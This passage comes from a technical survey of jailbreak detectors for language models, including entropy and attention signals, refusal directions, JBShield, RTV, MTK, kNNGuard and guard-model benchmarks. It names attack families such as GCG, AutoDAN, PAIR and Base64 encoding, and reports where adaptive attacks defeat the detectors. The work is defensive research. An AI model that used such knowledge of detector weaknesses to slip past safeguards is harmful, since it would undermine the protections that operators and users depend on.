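The method can also run on closed models whose APIs return the five highest token probabilities. Using those probabilities for the first 25 tokens of each answer, it caught 85.0% of attacks on GPT-4 with a 9.5% false-positive rate, and 91.2% on GPT-4o mini with a 13.3% false-positive rate.

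Candogan and colleagues also trained the same type of classifier on final-layer hidden states instead of output probabilities. On Vicuna, the false-positive rate on AlpacaEval fell from 12.5% to 0.25%, and detection improved for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. Detection of PAP fell from 84% to 64%, but that test had only 25 prompts. The output probabilities are computed from the final hidden state, so they can't contain more information about the prompt than that state does, and keeping only the top 50 discards some of that information.

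### Entropy across the layers

Confidence uses only the highest probability. Entropy uses the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and highest if every token is equally likely, at about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000. Low confidence usually goes with high entropy, but not always. At $T=1$, prompt A in the temperature example has lower confidence than prompt B but also lower entropy (0.58 compared with 0.67), because nearly all of A's probability is on two tokens.

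*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, June 2026) measures entropy inside the network using the logit lens, which applies the final matrix $W_U$ to an earlier layer's hidden state, as if the model stopped there. This gives a next-token distribution, and therefore an entropy, for every prompt token at every layer examined.

They compared simple summaries of entropy, such as its mean and maximum, with measures of its trend through the prompt. One trend measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps between consecutive tokens where entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If that direction is down and the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, monotonicity is 0.75, because three of the four steps go down. Another trend measure, Kendall's rank correlation, uses every pair of positions instead. In this example, entropy falls in nine pairs and rises in one,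 so the correlation is −0.8.

The typical direction was down for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and up for Gemma-7B. As with first-token confidence, someone needs labelled prompts to find it.

The table shows average AUROC over six pairings of a harmful and a harmless dataset, at a layer about 69% of the way through each model. The last column replaces the ordinary harmless prompts with harmless JailbreakBench prompts that resemble harmful requests.

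| Model | Kendall's correlation | Monotonicity | Monotonicity, lookalike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.798 | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.752 | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.796 | 0.759 | 0.436 |

The values in the last column are below 0.5, so the harmless lookalikes, such as "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste," tended to score as more harmful than the harmful prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether its meaning is harmful. They present the method as a diagnostic, not a finished detector. They had not yet compared it with prompt length, topic or perplexity, any of which might explain much of the separation on ordinary prompts.

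The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which contain harmful requests without jailbreak wrappers. The Llama and Gemma models were also base versions, which had not been trained to refuse. The high AUROCs are therefore little evidence of how well the method detects jailbreak prompts on a safety-trained model.

The paper's evidence for using trends and middle layers is weaker than its summary suggests. The score for Kendall's correlation fell from 0.796 at the chosen layer to 0.458 at the last layer on Gemma, but barely changed on Qwen3. On Llama, monotonicity already scored 0.931 at layer 4 of 32. On Gemma, the simple maximum entropy averaged 0.842 at the chosen layer, higher than any trend measure in the table.

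### Six signals on the same answers

A November 2026 paper compares output confidence and entropy with signals from the attention layers on newer models. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, use attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens:

$$H_{\text{attention}} = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i \log a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the share of attention on token $i$, and $K$ is the number of tokens. The result is 0 if all the attention is on one token and 1 if it is spread evenly. TERM is a defence, not a detector. It compares attention entropy during the answer with its level at the end of the prompt, and weakens or reverses one layer's update as the accumulated signal rises.

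To compare the signals, Dang and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B without the defence and recorded up to 32 tokens of each answer. Each model received 650 jailbreak prompts from seven attack families and 550 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They set each threshold so that at most 5% of the harmless training prompts triggered an alarm at any step. The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts detected by each step, where step 1 comes before the first token of the answer.

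| Signal | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TERM's accumulated signal, direction chosen from labelled data | 41.8% | 64.9% | 77.3% |
| Attention entropy | 36.0% | 45.5% | 75.1% |
| Change in attention entropy, relative to its recent average and spread | 0.0% | 39.9% | 43.6% |
| Next-token entropy | 4.9% | 8.2% | 16.0% |
| One minus the highest next-token probability | 2.7% | 4.9% | 14.8% |
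| Size of the change in attention entropy, in either direction | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |

At step 1, the fifth signal is FJD's confidence score without the instruction or an adjusted temperature, and it caught almost nothing. The threshold had to limit false alarms over all 32 steps, which makes detection at any single step look worse. The attacks also included prompts that the models would have refused, perhaps confidently. The models blocked an average of 37% of these attacks without a defence in the paper's main experiment. But even if the signal had caught only attacks that would have succeeded, it would have found fewer than a quarter of them by step 32. FJD's instruction might improve the result, but Dang and colleagues did not test it.

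Attention entropy did far better on the same answers. However, the fastest attention software never stores the full attention weights, so a server would need to do extra work to get them.

The choice of direction mattered a lot here too. In TERM's original direction, the accumulated signal detected almost no jailbreak prompts at any step. It became the best of the six only after Dang and colleagues used labelled training prompts to choose the direction. The defence uses the original direction, yet it blocks 97% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. The monitoring version uses a slightly different formula, but the contrast suggests that the defence's success is poor evidence that its signal can recognise jailbreak prompts.

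Results for attention entropy also depended on the choice of harmless prompts. In many layers, it separated harmful requests almost perfectly from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When Dang and colleagues used general harmless instructions instead, AUROC in many layers was near or below 0.5. They had chosen TERM's layers by comparing harmful requests with GSM8K, so an operator who copied that procedure could pick a layer that does no better than guessing at separating harmful requests from ordinary instructions.

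## Detection from hidden states without fine-tuning

Next-token probabilities depend only on the last layer's hidden state. A detector that uses only these probabilities can miss information that earlier layers computed and later layers overrode. For instance, a model may represent a request as harmful in its middle layers and still comply. Several detectors look for signs of harmfulness in earlier layers' hidden states, with little or no training. They differ mainly in how many labelled prompts they need and whether any of these must be jailbreak prompts.

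### Recognising harm and complying anyway

A jailbreak prompt can disguise the harmful request, or it can leave the request recognisable and add context that favours compliance. If the request stays recognisable, the hidden states should still show that it is harmful. The BELLS results suggest that the second kind of prompt is common, since models often answered questions they had separately classified as harmful.

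In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) randomly paired harmful prompts with harmless ones and subtracted one prompt's last-token hidden state from the other's. They used singular value decomposition to find the direction that best summarises these differences, and they call this direction the toxic concept. Multiplying a direction by the model's output matrix shows which words it makes more likely. At layer 24 of Mistral-7B, the top words for the toxic concept were "caution", "warning", "disclaimer" and "ethical". They got nearly the same words when they replaced the plain harmful prompts with GCG or PAIR prompts.

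The difference between jailbreak prompts and plain harmful ones gives another direction, the jailbreak concept. Its top words included "yes" and "sure" for PAIR prompts, and "character" and "persona" for AutoDAN's role-play prompts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model detects the harm in a jailbreak prompt, but that the jailbreak concept overrides that detection.

This explanation fits attacks in readable English better than it fits other attacks. For requests encoded in Base64, the toxic concept's top words included "decode" and "received". For Puzzler, an attack that only hints at the request, the top words were mostly fragments with no clear meaning. Yet JBShield, the detector built on these directions, classified both attacks with at least 99% accuracy on Mistral. It was probably detecting their unusual format, because subtracting harmless prompts from jailbreak prompts captures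 every difference between them, not only harm.

### Refusal directions

A refusal direction is the difference between a model's average hidden state on harmful prompts and its average on harmless ones. At layer $\ell$, it is

$$r_\ell = \mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}}$$

where each $\mu_\ell$ is an average of last-token hidden states. As Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, explain, Arditi and colleagues had tested such directions in 13 open chat models. Adding the direction to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests. Removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones and left their general abilities intact. The direction therefore helps to cause refusals, which a pattern that merely accompanies them would not.

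A detector can measure how closely a prompt's hidden state points along $r_\ell$, usually with cosine similarity. However, Arditi and colleagues found that GCG suffixes prevent refusals by weakening the refusal signal. A detector that flags a strong signal may therefore catch the prompts that the model is about to refuse and miss the ones it is about to answer. To address this, designers can read layers where the signal is still strong or look for an unusual pattern of refusal signals across layers.

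### HiddenDetect and its list of refusal words

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reads the signal from the middle and later layers. It is designed for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, but it also works on text alone.

They first collected words that models use when refusing harmful requests, then added refusal-related words that ranked among the top five at any layer. The final list has 20 entries, including "sorry", "illegal", "unfortunately" and "warning". The refusal vector $v$ has one entry per vocabulary item, which is 1 for the words on the list and 0 for all others. The score at each layer is

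$$F_\ell = \cos(W_U h_\ell,\, v)$$

where $W_U$ converts the last token's hidden state into a score for every word. Suppose the vocabulary has only four words and the first two are refusal words. Word scores of (4, 3, 0, 0) give a similarity of 0.99, and scores of (0, 1, 4, 3) give 0.14.

To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues ran six safe and six unsafe prompts through the model and measured the gap between the two groups' average scores at each layer. They kept the range of layers where the gap was larger than at the last layer, which was layers 16 to 29 for LLaVA-1.6-7B. The detector adds up a new prompt's scores over that range and flags the prompt if the total is above a threshold.

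Detection depends heavily on the choice of layers. On one set of image attacks, AUROC was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502 with only the rejected layers. The refusal signal peaked later and lower for jailbreak prompts than for direct requests, and attacks with later peaks succeeded more often. This supports the idea that the model detects the harm too late or too weakly to refuse.

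Over four datasets, HiddenDetect had an average AUROC of 0.922 on LLaVA, 0.903 on CogVLM and 0.826 on Qwen-VL. GradSafe scored 0.798, 0.776 and 0.721 on the same models. HiddenDetect fits no weights, but the twelve prompts used to choose its layers may have given it some advantage, because some of them resemble the test attacks. Several of the unsafe prompts put harmful text in an image, as many of the attacks do, and another is a role-play jailbreak.

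### JBShield's two tests

JBShield looks for harmfulness and jailbreaking separately. Setting it up takes 30 harmless, 30 harmful and 30 jailbreak prompts:

1. Find the layer where harmful and harmless prompts differ most, and compute the toxic concept there. Find the layer where jailbreak and plain harmful prompts differ most, and compute the jailbreak concept there.
2. For a new prompt, subtract the average harmless hidden state from its own at the toxic layer. Measure the cosine similarity between the result and the toxic concept.
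3. At the jailbreak layer, subtract the average harmful hidden state and compare the result with the jailbreak concept.
4. Flag the prompt if both similarities reach their thresholds.

A plain harmful request should pass because it lacks the jailbreak concept. The target model can still refuse it. A harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper should also pass, because it lacks the toxic concept. In principle, this avoids the false alarms that dedicated jailbreak detectors raised on such prompts in BELLS-O.

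Each threshold maximises TPR minus FPR on the calibration prompts. By this measure, a TPR of 95% with an FPR of 4% scores higher than a TPR of 90% with an FPR of 1%. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, about one alarm in 43 would be correct at the first setting and one in 12 at the second, so an operator would probably want a different rule.

Across five open models and nine attacks, JBShield averaged 95% accuracy and an F1 of 0.94. More calibration data did not always help. On Mistral, accuracy against PAIR rose from 55% with 10 calibration prompts of each type to 84% with 30, then fell to 79% with 50.

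JBShield's 30 jailbreak prompts also cover only one attack family. Derya and Sunar point out that it computes a separate jailbreak concept for each family and assumes that the defender knows which one to check for. Covering nine families takes 270 jailbreak prompts, and running all nine checks on every prompt could produce more false alarms. When Lin and colleagues tested JBShield on Llama 3 without giving it any jailbreak examples, its average F1 was 4.3 out of 100.

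Derya and Sunar also showed that an attacker who knows how JBShield works can defeat it.

### A refusal profile that fits neither group

Derya and Sunar's replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), needs only harmless and plain harmful prompts. For each of the last five tokens, it measures cosine similarity with the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B. These 15 numbers form the prompt's refusal profile. The profiles of harmless and harmful prompts form separate clusters, and RTV flags a prompt whose profile is far from both.

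The distance has to account for how the 15 numbers normally vary together. Derya and Sunar use Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the profile, $\mu$ is the cluster's average profile, and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how strongly each pair is correlated. Suppose a profile has just two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A prompt that is one unit above average on both has a distance of 1.03. A prompt that is one unit above average on one and one unit below average on the other has a distance of 4.47, because that combination is rare.

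RTV scores a prompt by its distance to the nearer cluster. The threshold is the 95th percentile of this score on the calibration prompts, 100 from each group. A plain harmful request is close to the harmful cluster, so RTV lets it through for the target model to refuse, much as Jain and colleagues' perplexity filter does.

The table compares the detection accuracy of RTV and JBShield on Llama-3-8B, with 50 prompts per attack:

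| Attack | Type | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJP | Prompts shared online | 91% | 96% |
| GCG | Optimised suffix | 98% | 88% |
| SAA | Template with optimised suffix | 100% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | Genetic search | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | Machine rewriting | 77% | 58% |
| DrAttack | Splitting the request | 97% | 100% |
| Puzzler | Indirect hints | 99% | 100% |
| Zulu | Translation | 99% | 100% |
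| Base64 | Encoding | 97% | 100% |

RTV averages 90% without jailbreak examples, surprisingly close to the 95% JBShield averages with them. The gap comes mostly from AutoDAN, PAIR and GCG attacks. PAIR's fluent prompts have refusal profiles close to those of harmless prompts, so they are hard to detect with an outlier test.

When Derya and Sunar set RTV to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught all 164 prompts that had defeated JBShield. When they set it to flag 1%, it caught 81% of them. They then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design, and their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests. However, that attack was adapted from a suffix attack, and RTV misses 42% of PAIR prompts even when they aren't designed to evade it. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because the test prompts came from the same datasets as the calibration prompts. Derya and Sunar tested only one model, and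 using RTV on another would require choosing layers for that model.

### MTK and the order of the neighbours

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MTK, a detector that compares each prompt with individual stored prompts instead of average directions. Its reference bank contains 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, called anchors, none of which are jailbreak prompts.

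At each layer, MTK sorts all 1,600 anchors by their distance from the new prompt's last-token hidden state. It then takes the $k$ nearest harmless anchors and averages their positions in the list. Tehabsim and colleagues write this average as

$$r_\ell = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

where $m_j$ is the number of malicious anchors ahead of the $j$-th nearest harmless one. Suppose $k$ is 3 and the four nearest anchors are harmless, malicious, harmless and harmless. The counts are 0, 1 and 1, so

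$$r_\ell = \frac{3+1}{2} + \frac{0+1+1}{3} = 2.67$$

This is the average of positions 1, 3 and 4. MTK uses $k = 10$ by default, so the score is 5.5 if the ten nearest anchors are all harmless, and 805.5 if all 800 malicious anchors come first.

Ranks discard the distances themselves, which can differ greatly in scale between layers and models. This also loses some useful information, because a prompt far from all the anchors can still have a normal rank if the harmless anchors are slightly closer than the malicious ones.

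The scores from all the layers form a trajectory. A harmless prompt should stay close to harmless anchors throughout. In the paper's illustration, AutoDAN prompts moved closer to the malicious anchors around layers 16 to 20, then towards the harmless ones after about layer 22. The layers where these shifts happen vary by model and attack, so MTK uses the whole trajectory instead of picking a few layers in advance.

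An isolation forest then measures how unusual the trajectory is. Each tree repeatedly picks a random layer and cut-off value, then splits the harmless training trajectories by whether their value at that layer is above or below the cut-off. An unusual trajectory takes fewer splits to separate from the rest because it has few similar neighbours. The forest converts the average number of splits into an anomaly score, and MTK flags prompts whose score exceeds a threshold set on harmless prompts.

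The comparisons need little computation. With 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, comparing a prompt with 1,600 anchors takes about 210 million multiplications, or 3% of what a 7-billion-parameter model needs to process one token. Storing the anchors takes about 420 megabytes at 16-bit precision.

Zhang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.94 over ten attacks on Llama 2. They also tested harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, MTK caught 95% of GCG attacks and flagged only 2% of these harmless prompts. The lower rate is surprising because these prompts are harder to classify than ordinary ones. The likely reason is that a quarter of the harmless anchors come from OR-Bench, which also supplied these test prompts.

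Giving other detectors OR-Bench prompts too usually reduced their false alarms on the lookalikes, but it also made most of them miss more attacks. For example, HiddenDetect's false-positive rate on the lookalikes fell from 6% to 4%, and its true-positive rate fell from 83% to 80%. MTK's result therefore doesn't come from the additional data alone. However, MTK might perform worse on lookalikes from an unfamiliar source.

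MTK also caught more adaptive suffix attacks than HiddenDetect, with 76% against 4% on Llama 2 and 85% against none on Vicuna. As with RTV, the test does not show how well MTK would detect an adaptive attacker who writes fluent prompts. MTK's results depend heavily on which anchors are in the bank.

### kNNGuard's vote among labelled prompts

kNNGuard needs a much smaller bank of 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts. An operator can change its policy by replacing those prompts, and Abdelfattah and colleagues report that building a new bank takes less than ten seconds.

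The method adds an instruction to each prompt asking the model to classify it, then reads the last token's hidden state at nine evenly spaced layers. At each layer, the 13 nearest prompts in the bank vote on the label, and closer neighbours have more influence:

$$s_\ell(x) = \frac{\sum_i y_i/d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the cosine distance to neighbour $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a rejected prompt and 0 for an allowed one. For example, if the three neighbours are rejected prompts at distances of 0.2 and 0.25 and an allowed prompt at 0.5, their weights are 5, 4 and 2, and the score is (5 + 4)/(5 + 4 + 2), or about 0.82. kNNGuard averages the layers' scores, giving more weight to layers that separate the bank's rejected and allowed prompts well.

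A separate branch runs the same vote on vectors from a small sentence encoder, which reads the text without the instruction. If one branch's score is clearly further from 0.5 than the other's, kNNGuard uses that score. Otherwise it blends the two.

The added instruction makes kNNGuard partly a prompted judge. The model processes a question about the prompt, and the detector reads the hidden states instead of a written verdict. The instruction probably makes the hidden states more informative, but it also changes all of them, so the server can't reuse the computation to answer the user and must run another forward pass.

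Abdelfattah and colleagues found that kNNGuard ran 2.7 times faster than the best comparable guardrail and ten times faster than a fine-tuned safety classifier. They describe its F1 as competitive with or better than that of fine-tuned guardrails across six domains, which covered off-topic prompts as well as security.

Long prompts are a serious weakness. Ronchetti tested kNNGuard with a bank of short prompts on detecting harmful content and on detecting answers that a retrieved passage does not support. The table shows the AUROC of the hidden-state branch.

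| Model | Task | Up to 256 tokens | 257 to 1,000 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Harmful content | 0.777 | 0.736 | 0.587 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Harmful content | 0.706 | 0.628 | 0.521 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Unsupported answers | 0.995 | 0.725 | 0.598 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Unsupported answers | 0.992 | 0.695 | 0.513 |

On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, AUROC was only 0.513 to 0.598. Last-token hidden states shift as prompts get longer, so a long prompt is far from every short prompt in the bank, whatever its content. That hidden state also summarises thousands of tokens, so a short harmful passage may barely affect it.

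Ronchetti's remedies need no training. Adding a separate bank for long prompts raised the average AUROC on long harmful content from 0.554 to 0.722. Reading the hidden state at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 0.828. One forward pass already produces those hidden states, so the second remedy adds little computation.

The sentence encoder still did better on long harmful prompts, even though it reads only the first 256 tokens. It scored 0.811 and 0.758 with the original bank and averaged 0.894 with the bank of long prompts. On the other task, it did no better than chance at any length, while the hidden states were nearly perfect on short inputs. That task requires checking an answer against a passage, which the language model does but the encoder cannot do. The topic alone may be enough to detect harmful content, which would leave less for the model's own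 signals to add. Ronchetti did not test jailbreak prompts, where the topic can be harder to see from the text.

### Tracking the answer as the model writes it

All of these detectors classify the prompt before the model starts to answer. TrajGuard instead compares the hidden states with its reference distributions as the model generates each token. It can therefore use evidence that no prompt detector has, such as the harmful content in a model's answers to Crescendo's mild messages.

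TrajGuard's reported defence rate averages 95%, with a detection time of 5.2 milliseconds per token. If the server had to wait for each check, an answer of 500 tokens would take 2.6 seconds longer. Like ASR, a defence rate may credit the detector with the target model's own refusals, so it is not equivalent to a TPR.

Anthropic's production probes also score answers token by token, but they learn their weights from labelled exchanges. TrajGuard avoids this training by using reference distributions, though someone still has to choose the datasets used to build them.

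### Where small trained classifiers come in

Some methods described in similar terms train a classifier. For example, Lin and colleagues call ALERT "zero-shot" but train two small neural networks for it, with 15 passes through a set of harmless and harmful prompts.

ALERT reads two intermediate results inside the feed-forward part of layer 4, which the model multiplies together on the way to the next hidden state:

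$$\text{output} = \text{context} \odot \text{gate}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. If a harmful prompt produces a context value of 5 and a gate value of 0, the product is 0, and the later hidden state contains no trace of the 5. ALERT therefore trains one classifier on the context values and another on the gate values, and averages their predictions. It also gives less weight to tokens that don't resemble ordinary text, so that noise in a jailbreak template doesn't obscure the request.

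In tests with three attacks on three sets of harmful requests, ALERT's average accuracy was 96.3% on Llama 3, 90.0% on Vicuna and 94.4% on Mistral. The next-best detectors scored 75.8%, 79.5% and 55.6%. When the researchers instead trained a classifier on ordinary hidden states from layer 4, it caught no AutoDAN prompts. This doesn't mean that hidden states lack the information needed to detect those prompts. The classifier averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt, whereas RTV and MTK use the last tokens and detect outliers.

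Lin and colleagues found the largest differences between prompt types in layers 3 and 4 and regard this as consistent with HiddenDetect. But HiddenDetect uses layers 16 to 29 on LLaVA, and RTV starts at layer 18. The methods measure different quantities, which may explain the disagreement. For the same reason, an operator can't reuse one method's choice of layer in another.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, describe their detection method as lightweight and free of model fine-tuning. Both descriptions are fair, since the target model's weights never change, but the method does train a classifier on labelled harmless and jailbreak prompts. It stacks the hidden states of many prompts into a three-dimensional block of numbers, indexed by prompt, token position and hidden dimension. It then approximates the block as a sum of $R$ simple patterns:

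$$\mathcal{X} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r \circ b_r \circ c_r$$

Here $a_r$ lists how strongly pattern $r$ appears in each prompt, $b_r$ how it varies over token positions, and $c_r$ how it varies over the hidden dimensions. The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the others. The classifier's input is then only $R$ numbers per prompt instead of hundreds of thousands.

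The separation between harmless and jailbreak prompts was similar in all the models examined, including base models not trained to refuse. This makes the result broader but less specific to jailbreaks, because separation without safety training must come at least partly from other differences between the two sets of prompts, such as topic, style or length. GradSafe's performance, by contrast, collapsed on a model without safety training.

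The table shows what each method needs before it can score a prompt, apart from its threshold. It leaves out TrajGuard's reference distributions.

| Method | Labelled prompts | Jailbreak examples | What the operator computes or fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 12 | At least 1 of the 12 | Refusal-word list and range of layers |
| JBShield | About 90 for one attack family | 30 per family | Two directions and two averages |
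| RTV | 200 | None | Refusal directions, two averages and two covariance matrices |
| MTK | 1,600 | None | Reference bank and isolation forest |
| kNNGuard | 100 | Optional | Reference bank and layer weights |
| ALERT | Harmless and harmful training set | None | Two neural networks |
| *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* | Harmless and jailbreak training set | Required | Patterns and a classifier |

Computing a refusal direction is similar to fitting a linear probe. A detector that takes the dot product of a hidden state and a refusal direction, then applies a threshold, has the same form as a linear probe, $w^\top h + b$. The only difference is that its weights come from subtracting two averages instead of from an optimisation algorithm. The subtraction takes a fraction of a second and can work with a few dozen prompts, which helps when examples are scarce. But it still depends on labelled data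 and, like a probe, can pick up any feature that happens to distinguish the two groups.

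## How trained and training-free detectors compare in the same tests

Most results so far come from a detector's own developers, who chose the attacks, the harmless prompts and the threshold, so results from different papers can conflict. Zhang and colleagues, who developed MTK, measured a mean AUROC of 0.380 for GradSafe on Vicuna-7B, which is worse than guessing. Tehabsim and colleagues later tested GradSafe on the same model against the same attack methods and measured 0.806.

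Two studies ran trained and training-free detectors on the same tests. Wang and colleagues compared training-free detectors with fine-tuned guard models, and Tehabsim and colleagues compared training-free detectors with a linear probe. Neither study tested both guard models and probes.

### Guard models and training-free detectors on nine attacks

Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B in nine ways. They used 1,000 jailbreak prompts shared online, 315 harmful requests in Bengali and 600 prompts from ActorAttack, a multi-turn method. They also ran six methods on 100 harmful requests each: GCG, AutoDAN, TAP, DrAttack, LLM-Fuzzer (which mutates human-written templates) and X-Teaming (in which several AI agents plan and adjust a conversation). GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

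The table gives the average attack success rate, with equal weight for each attack. The guard models listed read only the prompt. The middle column leaves out X-Teaming, and the last column gives results from the same experiment on Vicuna-13B.

| Guardrail | Type | ASR, Llama 3 | ASR, Llama 3, without X-Teaming | ASR, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% | 15.2% | 64.9% |
| Perplexity filter | Training-free | 23.9% | 14.9% | 57.0% |
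| SmoothLLM | Training-free | 30.3% | 23.5% | 53.7% |
| GradSafe | Training-free | 22.4% | 13.4% | 63.9% |
| Gradient Cuff | Training-free | 14.8% | 8.6% | 41.1% |
| Llama Guard | Trained | 22.7% | 14.2% | 50.6% |
| Prompt Guard | Trained | 16.3% | 7.0% | 34.3% |
| WildGuard | Trained | 14.3% | 4.1% | 18.5% |
| GuardReasoner | Trained | 13.5% | 3.7% | 15.6% |

Gradient Cuff, which requires no training, comes within 1.3 points of GuardReasoner on Llama 3. Six of the nine attacks had only 100 requests each, so chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

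However, Gradient Cuff's result comes from one attack, X-Teaming, which succeeded on 91% of requests with no guardrail, 64% with Gradient Cuff, and at least 85% with every other guardrail. On the other eight attacks, the average ASR against Gradient Cuff is more than twice that against WildGuard or GuardReasoner. The largest gap is on LLM-Fuzzer, which succeeded 36% of the time against Gradient Cuff and at most 1% against the two guard models. Gradient Cuff's advantage on X-Teaming nearly disappeared on Vicuna, where the attack succeeded 93% of the time.

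Vicuna has weaker safety training than Llama 3, and the two gradient-based detectors did much worse on it. GradSafe let through 99.5% of the attacks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the detectors' dependence on the target model's alignment. The average attack success rate with GuardReasoner hardly changed, because GuardReasoner reads only text. Detectors that use the target's own signals may therefore help least with weakly aligned models, which most need protection. GradSafe's threshold could explain part of its failure, since Tehabsim and colleagues caught 41% of attacks with one calibrated for Vicuna-7B.

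Training alone didn't guarantee a good result either. Llama Guard lowered the average ASR on Llama 3 by only one point. Prompt Guard caught every prompt shared online, but it missed 94% of TAP and DrAttack prompts and all Bengali prompts. The two leading detectors were both trained on adversarial and plain prompts.

### What the averages leave out

Llama 3 refused or failed to answer most of the attacks by itself, which hides many of the guardrails' misses. For example, WildGuard let through 79.7% of the Bengali prompts, but only 4.4% of those attacks succeeded, the same share as with no guardrail. Gradient Cuff let through 26.9% of all attacks, GuardReasoner 28.0% and WildGuard 35.2%, regardless of how Llama 3 answered. This measure favours Gradient Cuff because its first test counts the target model's own refusals as detections.

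Zhang and colleagues got a very different result for Gradient Cuff on Llama-3-8B, with a mean AUROC of 0.432. If they calculated the AUROC from the gradient norm alone, they left out the refusal test, which may explain part of the difference.

SmoothLLM appears to make the model less safe. Wang and colleagues suggest that its character changes work mainly against suffix attacks, but that can't explain why the ASR is higher than with no defence. Most of the increase comes from ActorAttack, where the reported ASR is 89.3% with SmoothLLM and 22.7% without it. The share of ActorAttack prompts that passed SmoothLLM is also 89.3%, and the two figures match on Vicuna too (87.7%), so someone may have entered the wrong number. If SmoothLLM had no effect on ActorAttack, its average ASR on Llama 3 would be about 22.9%, just below the undefended rate.

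The perplexity filter flagged 38% of the GCG prompts on Llama 3 and none from the other eight attacks. The average attack success rate (ASR) with the filter is slightly above the undefended rate because TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming write new prompts for each guardrail, so their results vary from run to run.

### Delay, memory and false alarms

GuardReasoner and Gradient Cuff were the slowest guardrails on harmless prompts. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and Gradient Cuff samples many answers from the target model. Most of the others added no more than half a second, and the delay from Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and the perplexity filter was negligible.

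GuardReasoner needed the most extra memory, and Gradient Cuff needed almost none. Hu and colleagues had measured a 16-gigabyte increase for Gradient Cuff, but they ran its calls in parallel. GradSafe used more memory than several of the guard models because it has to store gradients.

Gradient Cuff flagged 8.3% of the 805 ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval, the highest rate of any guardrail. Hu and colleagues had reported rates of 2.2% and 3.4% for it on their own harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues also used 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, which sound dangerous but are harmless. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of these, and the published scores imply similar rates for GuardReasoner and Gradient Cuff. A version of SelfDefend, which Wang's group had developed, had the highest rate at 22.1%.

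The study ranks the guardrails by averaging five normalised scores: ASR, share of attacks let through, delay, memory and false-positive rate. Prompt Guard ranks first even though it let through 59.7% of the attacks on Llama 3, and GuardReasoner, when reading only prompts, ranks last despite having the lowest ASR. This ranking depends on giving memory and delay as much weight as security, which few operators would do.

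The models and guards in the study are also old. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and Vicuna from 2023, and Meta has replaced Llama Guard and Prompt Guard with newer versions. The results are therefore more useful for comparing types of detector than for choosing a product now.

Each guardrail also had a different false-positive rate. Gradient Cuff would catch fewer attacks if an operator recalibrated it to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, but we can't tell from the study how many fewer. In November 2026, Tehabsim and colleagues addressed this problem by setting every detector's threshold on the same harmless prompts.

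### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Their study compares MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe, with a windowed perplexity filter as a baseline. The target models are Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. The twelve attack families come from MTK's published code, and three of them are versions of PAP written by different models.

The researchers first set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a set of curated instructions. They then measured how many harmless prompts from ToxicChat, written by real users, each detector flagged at the same threshold:

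| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

All but one of the 20 rates are above 5%. The researchers set the thresholds with only 200 Dolly prompts, so a rate of up to about 9% could be due to chance. Most are higher. Results on WildChat, another collection of real conversations, were similar, and removing prompts with obvious jailbreak wording made little difference.

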